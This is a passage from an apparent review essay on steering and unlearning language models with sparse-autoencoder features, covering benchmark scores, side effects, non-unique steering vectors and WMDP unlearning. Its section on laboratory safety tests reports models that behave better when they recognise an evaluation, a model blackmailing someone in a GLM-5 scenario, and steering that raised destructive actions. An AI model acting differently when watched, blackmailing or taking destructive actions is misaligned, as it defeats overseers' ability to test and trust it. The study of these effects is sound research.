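The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on the list. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model predict those tokens. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a strong steering edit, and for each run compute

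P = (1 − r/N) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank and N is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both. One layer-8 feature was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it had no useful effect. At high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength led the model to write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

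It seems normal for a feature to respond to one concept and promote a different one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent describe both what activates a feature and what amplifying it promotes. For 215 features from Gemma-2-2B, both descriptions passed their tests, and in 70.7% of these the two descriptions differed in meaning. They were usually still related. For example, a feature active on text about tourism promoted place names such as Malibu and Kauai. About 7% had no clear connection, such as a feature active on "progress" that promoted British forms like "whilst". Language models helped to write, score and classify the descriptions, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, an operator who labelled the tourism feature from the text that activates it would probably mispredict the effect of steering it.

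### Steering scores on AxBench

Most recent comparisons of steering methods use AxBench, a benchmark released in 2025. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a judge model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score, also from 0 to 2, is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. One baseline is prompting, in which another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the tested model receives it before the task.

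SAE features did badly in the original results. Arad and colleagues set those results beside their own for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned with weak supervision) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
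| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they get that figure by comparing their filtered score with the original one. Their own rerun without a filter already scored much higher than the original, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the baseline averages include all concepts. The filter is useful for choosing among features, but it doesn't help an operator whose concept has no feature that passes.

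Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found a selection rule that did better than the output score. For each feature, they measure how much amplifying it changes the model's confidence, defined as the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens with the sign reversed. They then favour features that produce large changes in either direction. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with these average AxBench scores:

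| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

On these averages, the new rule does 13–41% better than the output score, less than the 52.5% overall improvement Wang and colleagues report. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may inflate the result.

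The same experiment shows that a convincing label is a poor guide to steering. Wang and colleagues scored each SAE on how well a language model could predict its features' activity from their descriptions. SAEs with higher scores tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores had no clear relationship with how much an SAE gained from selection (−0.07), though this result is weaker than it may seem because an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve.

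The output score may not work everywhere. Liu and colleagues used their two-ended descriptions to select features for 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, and averaged the steering score over different shares of concepts retained. Their method scored 23.2% higher than no selection and 30.5% higher than selecting by output score, which implies that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than no selection.

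The strongest case for SAE steering comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used each feature as a simple classifier that assigns a tag if the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. For each of eleven forums, they discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs. Clamping these features in Gemma-2-9B gave AxBench scores close to the LoRA baseline on several forums. These scores were well above the original results for difference of means, but still below prompting. The gap with prompting mostly closed when they counted only whether the concept appeared, which suggests that the steered responses scored lower mainly because they were less fluent or followed the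 instruction less closely. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it better suited to research than to production.

Their comparison favours SAEs in some respects. They tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, while the original benchmark used one strength for all features. They also started from features and looked for labels that fit them, whereas an operator usually has to start from the concept. They took the LoRA and difference-of-means scores from the original benchmark without rerunning those methods on the new, simpler labels. Prompting improved with these labels, so the other baselines might have improved too.

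Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output-score filter made little difference, which means that features selected almost entirely for detecting a topic also controlled it fairly well. This seems to conflict with the rest of the evidence, but Guo and colleagues proved only that detection can't guarantee control, so the two can still occur together in a particular model. The tasks also differed, since Guo and colleagues measured small or natural-sized changes in the probability of one specific answer, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to very high values and checked whether a broad topic appeared. Good detectors may therefore be adequate for pushing a model towards a topic but much less reliable for changing a particular answer.

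### Mean differences and language control

Prompting isn't always the strongest baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is, averaged over 32 languages. Prompting scored 67.7 in English and 67.3 in the target language. Steering with a difference of means scored 84.5 when computed on the raw activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE features.

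The SAE may not account for the whole gap of 42.2 points. After separate tuning, the raw-activation edit was at layer 20 and the SAE edit at layer 25, and SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers. Both edits had a nominal strength of 5, but they needn't have changed the activation by the same amount. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the result favours one complete procedure over another and doesn't isolate the SAE as the cause. Information lost in the reconstruction is unlikely to explain the gap, since the SAE method added the reconstruction error back. A linear probe on the raw activations also scored only 48.6, so a method can do badly here without an SAE. For an operator who has labelled examples and wants a single well-defined change, though, the difference of means takes fewer resources and is still the method that others need to outperform.

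### Edits that work through an unused route

An edit can change the output as intended even if the edited direction is not where the model represents the concept. Makelov and colleagues (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another.

In their example, the small network from earlier, an input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the second activation into the first along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along that direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Yet the third entry, which normally carries the value to the output, is still 1. The patch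 used the difference in the first entry, which has no effect on the output, to change the second entry, which is normally zero.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. To detect it, they remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero and patch along what remains. If the effect disappears, they consider the direction suspect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) mainly object that this test also rejects correct answers. The direction (0, 0, 1) contains only the third entry, which is the route the network really uses, but it keeps just 20% of its effect after the removal. The misleading direction keeps 40%, so the test penalizes the correct direction more. Rescaling what remains to length one doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues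 argue that natural activations often vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a good description of the model will include some of these directions. In their view, these patches reveal facts about the network's geometry and aren't illusions.

They also question the evidence from real models. One experiment used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these right, but patching the suspect directions changed its answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the gap between the two names' scores shrank, and that gap can shrink long before the answer changes. They make a good case against the detection test and against treating the problem as established in GPT-2. But the arithmetic of the example still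 holds, and the edit in it gives the right output without changing the normal route.

A misleading direction may not matter for steering, because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature can be useful for control even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. It matters for unlearning, because ablating the direction can leave the information in the model. If we ablate it when the input is 5, the activation changes from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The third entry still holds the 5, and the second entry only cancels it in the output. Anyone who resets the second entry to zero gets the 5 back.

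### Large effects and selective effects

Choosing features by their measured effect removes the many that describe a concept well and do nothing when edited. However, these methods select more for the size of an effect than for its precision. Suppose one feature raises the score for past tense by 2 and barely affects anything else, while another raises it by 3 and also raises positive sentiment by 3. Ranking by attribution on tense puts the second feature first. Ranking by the change in the model's confidence ignores the intended concept, so it can favour any feature that disturbs the model's predictions.

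AxBench would detect some of the damage, because its judge gives lower scores to broken or irrelevant text. A fluent, on-task answer about the right topic would still get full marks if steering had also changed its tone or made it less accurate. The gradient method could help detect such changes, because the same calculation works for any output that someone can specify and requires one more backward pass per prompt. But it would cover only the side effects that someone had thought to list.

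## What steering one feature does to other concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects of steering by measuring several concepts at once, using artificial sentences whose properties they knew in advance. Steering a feature for one concept usually changed others too, even though standard measures suggested that the extractors had separated the concepts well.

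### Sentences with four known concepts

The sentences came from a grammar that makes random choices. Each of the 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

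The grammar also let the researchers set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and a science topic, anywhere from 0 to 1. They varied the correlation only in the extractors' training data and left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged. The extractors included ReLU and TopK SAEs, a newer design called SpADE, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from differences between texts.

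Mueller and colleagues first measured how well the best single feature tracked each concept. Supervised probes did much better than any method without labels, and SSAEs did best among the methods without labels. Most methods got worse once the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5. SSAEs maintained their performance until the two concepts always occurred together, as the theory behind SSAEs predicts.

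They then measured how the concepts were spread across features and found that most features carried information about only one concept, with little sign of entanglement. But each concept was spread over many features, and a simple classifier needed at least ten of them before its gains levelled off. From these results, an operator would expect steering a single feature to be weak in some contexts but to have few side effects.

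### Steering independence and selectivity

To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose one feature for each of the 11 concept values. To choose it, they trained a probe on the model's final layer to detect the value, then used gradients to find the feature that contributed most to the probe's score. They set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data, kept the reconstruction error, and used final-layer probes to measure the change in every concept value. They trained these measuring probes on sentences with no correlations between concepts, so that a probe for one concept wouldn't respond to another.

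Let E(i→j) be the size of the change in the log-probability of value j when they steer the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of i = E(i→i) / Σⱼ E(i→j)

independence of i = E(i→i) / Σⱼ E(j→i)

Selectivity is low when steering the feature for concept i changes many other concepts, and independence is low when steering the features for other concepts changes i. The sums for both measures exclude other values of the same concept, because making "news" more likely necessarily makes the other domains less likely.

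The first number in each table cell is for extractors trained on data with a correlation of 0.1, and the second is for a correlation of 0.9.

| Model and extractor | Average selectivity | Highest selectivity | Average independence | Highest independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.27, 0.30 | 0.74, 0.61 | 0.29, 0.36 | 0.76, 1.00 |
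| Pythia-70M, SSAE | 0.33, 0.62 | 0.85, 2.74 | 0.28, 0.42 | 0.76, 1.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.16, 1.06 | 0.21, 0.23 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | 0.25, 0.32 | 1.21, 1.01 | 0.21, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SSAE | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.98 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.29, 0.51 |

Most of the averages are close to 0.3. At a selectivity of 0.3, a feature's summed side effects are about 3.3 times (1/0.3) as large as its effect on the target. When the target is a domain, that total is spread over seven values of other concepts, so each changes on average by nearly half as much as the target. For tense or voice, it is spread over nine values, and each changes by a little over a third as much.

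The sum counts some side effects twice. An edit that makes past tense more likely also makes present tense less likely, and both changes go into the total. The score also depends on how many concepts the researchers track, so a selectivity of 0.3 among 11 values isn't comparable with 0.3 among 100.

Mueller and colleagues seem generous in describing the highest scores as evidence that each extractor recovered at least one concept selectively. The best feature in Gemma-2-2B scored 1.21, which means its summed side effects were 83% as large as its effect on the target. Only the SSAE feature that scored 2.74 in Pythia-70M was clearly better, at 36%.

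Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to most scores. Correlated text therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects, and balancing the data probably wouldn't remove them. For SSAEs in Pythia-70M, average selectivity rose with the correlation, from 0.33 to 0.62, but in Gemma-2-2B it fell slightly.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

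Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and predicted the result by adding the features' separate effects. The predictions explained 93% to 100% of the variation (R² of 0.93 to 1.00). The researchers call such features disjoint, meaning that they act on separate parts of the activation space.

The effects of steering two features can add together exactly even when each feature also changes the other's concept. Suppose that steering a past-tense feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering a sentiment feature raises them by 0.5 and 2, respectively. Steering both raises them by 2.5 and 3, the sums of the separate effects, so neither edit alters the effect of the other.

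Additivity is also weaker evidence of separate subspaces than the word "disjoint" suggests. If a probe's score is a linear function of the activation, the effects of any two added vectors will sum, even if the vectors point in the same direction. The SSAE edits and the probes were both at the final layer, so if the probes read the same activations that the edits changed, linearity alone would produce an R² of 1.00. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, whose edits passed through half of the model before reaching the probes, because it suggests that the later layers responded almost linearly, even to very strong edits.

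That could help an operator cancel side effects. In the example, subtracting half of the sentiment edit from the tense edit leaves a rise of 1.75 in past tense and no change in sentiment. This assumes that effects also add up when one edit is negative, and it works only for concepts the operator has measured.

### How much weight the study can bear

The sentences are much less varied than ordinary text, so SAEs trained on them may not be typical. The ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half of their features active at a time, compared with less than 1% in public SAEs trained on natural text. But the TopK SAEs were sparse and had similar selectivity, so a lack of sparsity doesn't explain the side effects.

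The probes are a larger concern. They measure whether a classifier would detect a concept in the model's final layer, not whether the concept appears in the text the model writes. On unedited sentences, the probes were nearly perfect on their own concepts and no better than chance on the others. But setting a feature to five times its maximum may produce activations unlike those in the probes' training data, so some of the measured side effects could be probe errors. If effects are linear, the strength of the edit matters less, because doubling it would double both the intended effect and the side effects, leaving selectivity the same.

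The selection rule may also have made the results look worse. Mueller and colleagues steered only one feature per concept, even though each concept was spread over at least ten, and they chose it for the size of its effect. A weaker feature, or a combination of several, might have been more selective. The study shows that a common way of choosing features is unselective, but it doesn't rule out better edits to the same models. The researchers also say that they aimed to study why steering fails, and that measuring how often it fails in practice would take a larger benchmark.

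### Whether steering needs a unique direction

Steering arguably doesn't require a guarantee that the vector is unique. If a vector changes the output in the right way, an operator may not care that a different one would have worked just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such alternatives always exist and that steering can work despite them.

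Their argument uses a matrix J, the Jacobian, which converts a small change in an activation into the resulting change in the model's output scores (its logits). Adding αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately αJv. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The vectors that J maps to zero form its null space. If the null space contains any vector other than zero, v has infinitely many equivalents.

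The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that J has a null space large enough to matter in a real model. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry in the activation, so it has far more rows than columns and need not have a null space. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be in the null space for every prompt the operator cares about.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from activations. The activations vary appreciably in only 57–63 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116–139 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and they treat the remaining dimensions as inert. But they used only 200 prompts, and 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, so most dimensions would appear inert in any model of this size.

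A more basic problem with this estimate is that a direction that natural activations never use can still affect the output, as it did in the small network in the previous section. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that their estimated space is the null space of J.

### Testing the evidence for equivalent vectors

Their main experiment covers five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector of length one at right angles to v, steered the model on 100 prompts with v and with the sum, and had classifiers score the text for the trait. Averaged over ten random vectors and all five traits, the scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference.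 With 100 prompts per steering vector, chance alone would produce differences of roughly this size.

The result is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v, because only the perpendicular vector was scaled to length one. If v has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5%. Two vectors that similar should have similar effects whether or not the steering direction is unique. Even so, in a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

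If v changes the trait only slightly compared with no steering, almost any two vectors will look equivalent. The published effect sizes for the trait scores don't show whether this is the case, because they compare steered outputs only with each other. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but the outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They consider this striking evidence that steering vectors aren't unique, but we would also see this result if neither vector had much effect on the classifier.

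The most useful evidence is an experiment in an appendix that added a random vector, perpendicular to v and equally long, and measured the change in the logits. A vector in the null space would have left the logits unchanged, but this one changed them by 54–105% as much as v did. Random perpendicular vectors are therefore not even approximately in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector to v changed the logits only 0.47–0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v is a bigger edit. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors of length L are about 1.41L apart, whereas v and its modified version are only L apart. Distance alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, and all five Qwen results are between 0.67 and 0.73.

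The lower ratios in Llama have a similar explanation. For formality, v changed the logits by 119 and the perpendicular vector changed them by 64. If a random replacement has as large an effect as the perpendicular vector, but in an unrelated direction, replacing v should change the logits by √(119² + 64²), or about 135, which is close to the measured change of 137.

A further test on different kinds of prompts showed differences of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes these differences to noisier classifiers, but the measure divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise would normally make a real difference look smaller.

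### Harmless and harmful non-uniqueness

The experiments don't establish that steering vectors have a large set of equivalents, but the objection behind them is still partly right. Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on what the alternative vectors do. Suppose that an activation has three entries, and that the model uses the first for tense and the second for sentiment and ignores the third. Here are three vectors that someone might use to steer tense:

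| Vector | Change in tense | Change in sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 5) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Using (1, 0, 5) instead of (1, 0, 0) is harmless because the output is the same, but using (1, 1, 0) changes the output in a way that a test measuring only tense can't detect. Most of Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests have this limitation because they scored each output only for the steered trait. Their logit measurements show how much else can change when the added vector is as long as v.

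Two vectors can also be equivalent for one kind of edit and not for another. Suppose an operator ablates tense from the activation (2, 0, 3) by removing the component along the steering vector. With (1, 0, 0), the result is (0, 0, 3), so tense is gone. With (1, 0, 5), the result is about (1.35, 0, −0.27), which keeps about two thirds of the tense value. The second vector works for steering by addition but is unsuitable for suppressing the concept, so an operator can't assume that a direction that steers well is the right one to ablate for unlearning.

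### Prompts that respond in the wrong direction

A steering vector can also have different effects on different prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat with contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced. Braun used 36 datasets of two-option questions about behaviours such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. Braun built each vector from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 other questions.

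On average, steering made the intended answer more likely relative to the alternative, but on about a third of the questions it made it less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and it counts tiny shifts as well as large ones. A shortage of data doesn't explain the failures, since for most datasets the steering vectors computed from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those computed from 500.

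Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering works:

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each training pair. It is high when the pairs all differ in roughly the same direction.
- **Separability** is the distance between the average positive and negative activations along the steering vector, relative to how spread out each group is.

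Datasets that scored higher on either measure tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved in the wrong direction.

Agreement between pairs would matter because an average vector can steer some of them the wrong way. Suppose the activation difference is (2, 0) for two thirds of the pairs and (−1, 1) for the rest. The average is (1, 0.33), which suits the majority well. But it has a negative projection on the direction that represents the behaviour for the others, so adding it moves their activations the wrong way, even though the average effect is positive.

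Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of the behaviour. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is a set of correlations across datasets, at one layer of one model. It is also unclear whether a better direction exists for the difficult behaviours. Trained classifiers did separate the positive and negative activations in a poorly steerable dataset, but with only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups it was trained on.

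Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem either. Braun compared seven prompt designs, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Different designs often produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no design was clearly better on average. Steering still shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of the questions.

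The vectors' effects differed much more on individual questions than on average. For some pairs of designs, the effects were negatively correlated, so one vector tended to work well on questions where the other worked badly. This harmful non-uniqueness isn't visible in average scores. An operator can check both of Braun's measures before steering the model, which makes them an easy warning sign, but they apply to whole datasets and don't identify which prompts will fail.

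### Steering in laboratories' safety tests

Side effects have different consequences when researchers steer a model to learn about it. AI companies test their models in staged scenarios, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can check for this by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the scenario again.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found SAE features related to evaluations that became active more often over the later stages of training, and steered the model along them (Hua, *Tim Hua's Shortform*). A review essay, *Balancing rigor and utility*, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% without steering and 8% with the evaluation-awareness vector subtracted. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and its system card, quoted in *Avoiding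 steering awareness by optimizing steering*, describes the effects as modest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the same kind of test.

The obvious interpretation of the 8%, that the model had held back from misbehaving because it recognised the test, assumes that the edit changed little besides test awareness. Hua mentions that one of the features in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment was for "AI safety". If such a feature also makes the model more careful about safety, suppressing it could cause misbehaviour that wouldn't occur in real use, and the test would overstate the risk.

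An entangled feature could also hide a problem. Suppose removing test awareness would by itself raise the rate of misbehaviour by 8 percentage points, but the edit also makes the model more cautious, which lowers the rate by 8 points. The experiment would show no change, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

The usual control is to steer with an unrelated vector and see whether that changes the behaviour too. The UK AI Security Institute tried this with GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The available account is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, so the details need some caution. One control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. It changed the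 blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

Steering with the shelf vector in one direction typically led to blackmail, while steering in the other led to no blackmail, and the model wrote that it was in an evaluation. The vector therefore did more than make the model worse in general. Because an unrelated vector is not a neutral baseline, subtracting its effect from the main vector's could make the result larger or smaller, depending on the control. Smith reports that the team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real changes in behaviour during tests, but wanted more evidence before relying on them.

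Random vectors may be too weak a control. In a discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a commenter who replicated the work measured how a steering vector changed a model's scores on personality tests. The vector lowered agreeableness from 77 to 62 and raised power-seeking from 19 to 33. With a random Gaussian vector, the scores were 78 and 24. The shelf vector may have given a different result because a vector computed from real sentences lies within the directions in which activations normally vary, while a random vector lies mostly outside them. The two experiments differed in too many ways to confirm this.

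The same commenter also split the vector into two parts, one for the evaluator and one for the grading criterion. The evaluator part alone raised power-seeking to 42, while the criterion part lowered it to 13. The commenter described these results as rushed, but they illustrate how one vector can combine components with opposite effects.

Evaluation awareness may be more than one concept. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between a model reasoning that someone is testing its abilities and reasoning that someone is testing its limits. Qwen3-32B's compliance with requests was 24–46 percentage points higher when it thought the test was about its abilities than when it thought the test was about its limits. Suppressing both kinds of awareness with one vector could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind was more common in the test.

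Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes similarly mixed behaviour. Its researchers used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model represented the situation as a test, and it behaved well. In others they indicated that it represented the situation as a test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Reading activations avoids the side effects of an edit, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it represented the situation as real.

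Steering with emotion vectors can also have effects that are easy to miss. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones did the opposite. An operator who steered a model to sound more cheerful and checked only its tone would have no reason to expect more destructive actions.

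The best evidence that this kind of steering can work comes from a model whose hidden behaviour the researchers had created themselves. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, optional notes in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. A steering vector then made the model act during evaluations as it did in deployment. The researchers knew how the model behaved outside evaluations, so they could check directly whether the steering had worked. But if steering also changed the model's caution or honesty, this would probably have little effect on type hints, whereas it could directly change the result of a test for blackmail.

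## Removing knowledge by suppressing features

Unlearning is harder than steering. A steering edit works if the output changes as intended, but an unlearned model should be unable to use the chosen knowledge however someone words the question. It should also keep closely related knowledge. For example, an operator who wants a model to lose expertise in making viruses more dangerous probably still wants it to explain vaccines.

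Most methods that use SAE features for this follow the same procedure:

1. Run texts from the forget set and the retain set through the model and record how active each feature is on both.
2. Rank the features by how much more active they are on the forget set.
3. Choose the top few (from five to several hundred, depending on the method), usually leaving out any that are often active on the retain set.
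4. Suppress the chosen features, either while the model runs or by training the model so that they stay quiet.
5. Measure how well the model answers questions about each kind of knowledge.

The first three steps choose features based on what they detect, so suppressing them may not change the right part of the model's behaviour.

### Two benchmarks and a rival method

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The benchmark also provides texts on what the model should forget and what it should retain. For biology, the forget texts are research papers on expert-level virology, and the retain texts are papers on general biology. Researchers mostly use MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on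 many subjects, to check whether the model keeps its other knowledge.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests much narrower forgetting. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. The authors are fictitious, so the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The forgotten and retained authors also share the same style, vocabulary and question format, which makes them hard to separate.

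The usual competitor is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few of the model's layers. In the form that Ren and colleagues give, it minimises the average of

‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h and h₀ are the activations of the changed and original models, x_f and x_r are forget and retain texts, and u is a fixed random direction. The first term pushes activations on forget texts towards a meaningless point at a distance c from zero. The second term keeps activations on retain texts where they were.

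### The first attempt

SAE-based unlearning starts with Farrell, Lau and Conmy's *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). They used two small Gemma models and the biology part of WMDP. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma-2B, the older model.

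The first experiment used a single feature in Gemma-2B that was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One test question asked about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still assigned a probability above 0.99 to the right answer, A. Clamping the feature to negative values changed little until about −10, and at around −20 the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to C, a wrong answer. The feature's highest value on the biology texts was about 11, so setting it to zero could move an activation by at most about 11 units along the feature's direction, while clamping it to −20 moved the activation by more than 20.

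A model that had simply lost the relevant knowledge should spread its probability over the four options, so near-certainty in C is odd. The edit held up fairly well when the options were reordered. The model answered correctly in 5 of the 24 orderings, and guessing would give about 6. For other combinations of feature and question, the edit made the model answer incorrectly in anywhere from 2 to 24 orderings. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether such edits destroy knowledge or replace it with something false.

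Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together in the newer Gemma-2-2B. This lowered WMDP accuracy about as much as RMU did. It did more damage than RMU on unrelated MMLU questions, but less to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. They concluded that the approach could not succeed without a large change to either SAE training or the intervention.

### What the random directions show

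Clamping an SAE feature uses the encoder to determine where to intervene and the decoder direction to determine which way to push the activation. The method might therefore work by detecting biology and then pushing the activation so far from its normal value that the model can't answer. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the encoder and replacing each chosen feature's decoder direction with that of a randomly chosen feature.

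In Gemma-2-2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge than the biology directions and did more damage to the model's performance on ordinary text, but in Gemma-2B they worked as well as the biology directions.

The result for Gemma-2B is hard to reconcile with removing a concept. If a large push in any direction works, the feature is only detecting biology, and the push then disrupts whatever the model was computing. In Gemma-2-2B the direction clearly mattered, but this doesn't show that the edit removed the concept, because later layers may simply be more sensitive to a large push along a direction they normally use. If the knowledge is in the feature, ablation should work, since it removes exactly what the feature contributes, but Farrell and colleagues found it ineffective.

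Fine-tuning experiments have produced similar results. In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods related to RMU. One trains the model to add a fixed vector to its activations on forget texts, and the other trains it to remove the component along a vector. They tested each method with a random vector and with a direction for truthfulness, neither of which has anything to do with weapons. In the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, WMDP accuracy started at 54.4%. Adding the random vector reduced it to 25.6%, and adding the truthfulness vector reduced it to 28.2%. Removing the random direction left it at 50.2%, while removing the truthfulness direction reduced it to 32.9% and lowered the MMLU score by 6.4 points. Adding a large vector in almost any direction seems to be enough to spoil the answers, whereas removing a direction has an effect only if the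 model was using it, perhaps for something other than the knowledge being removed.

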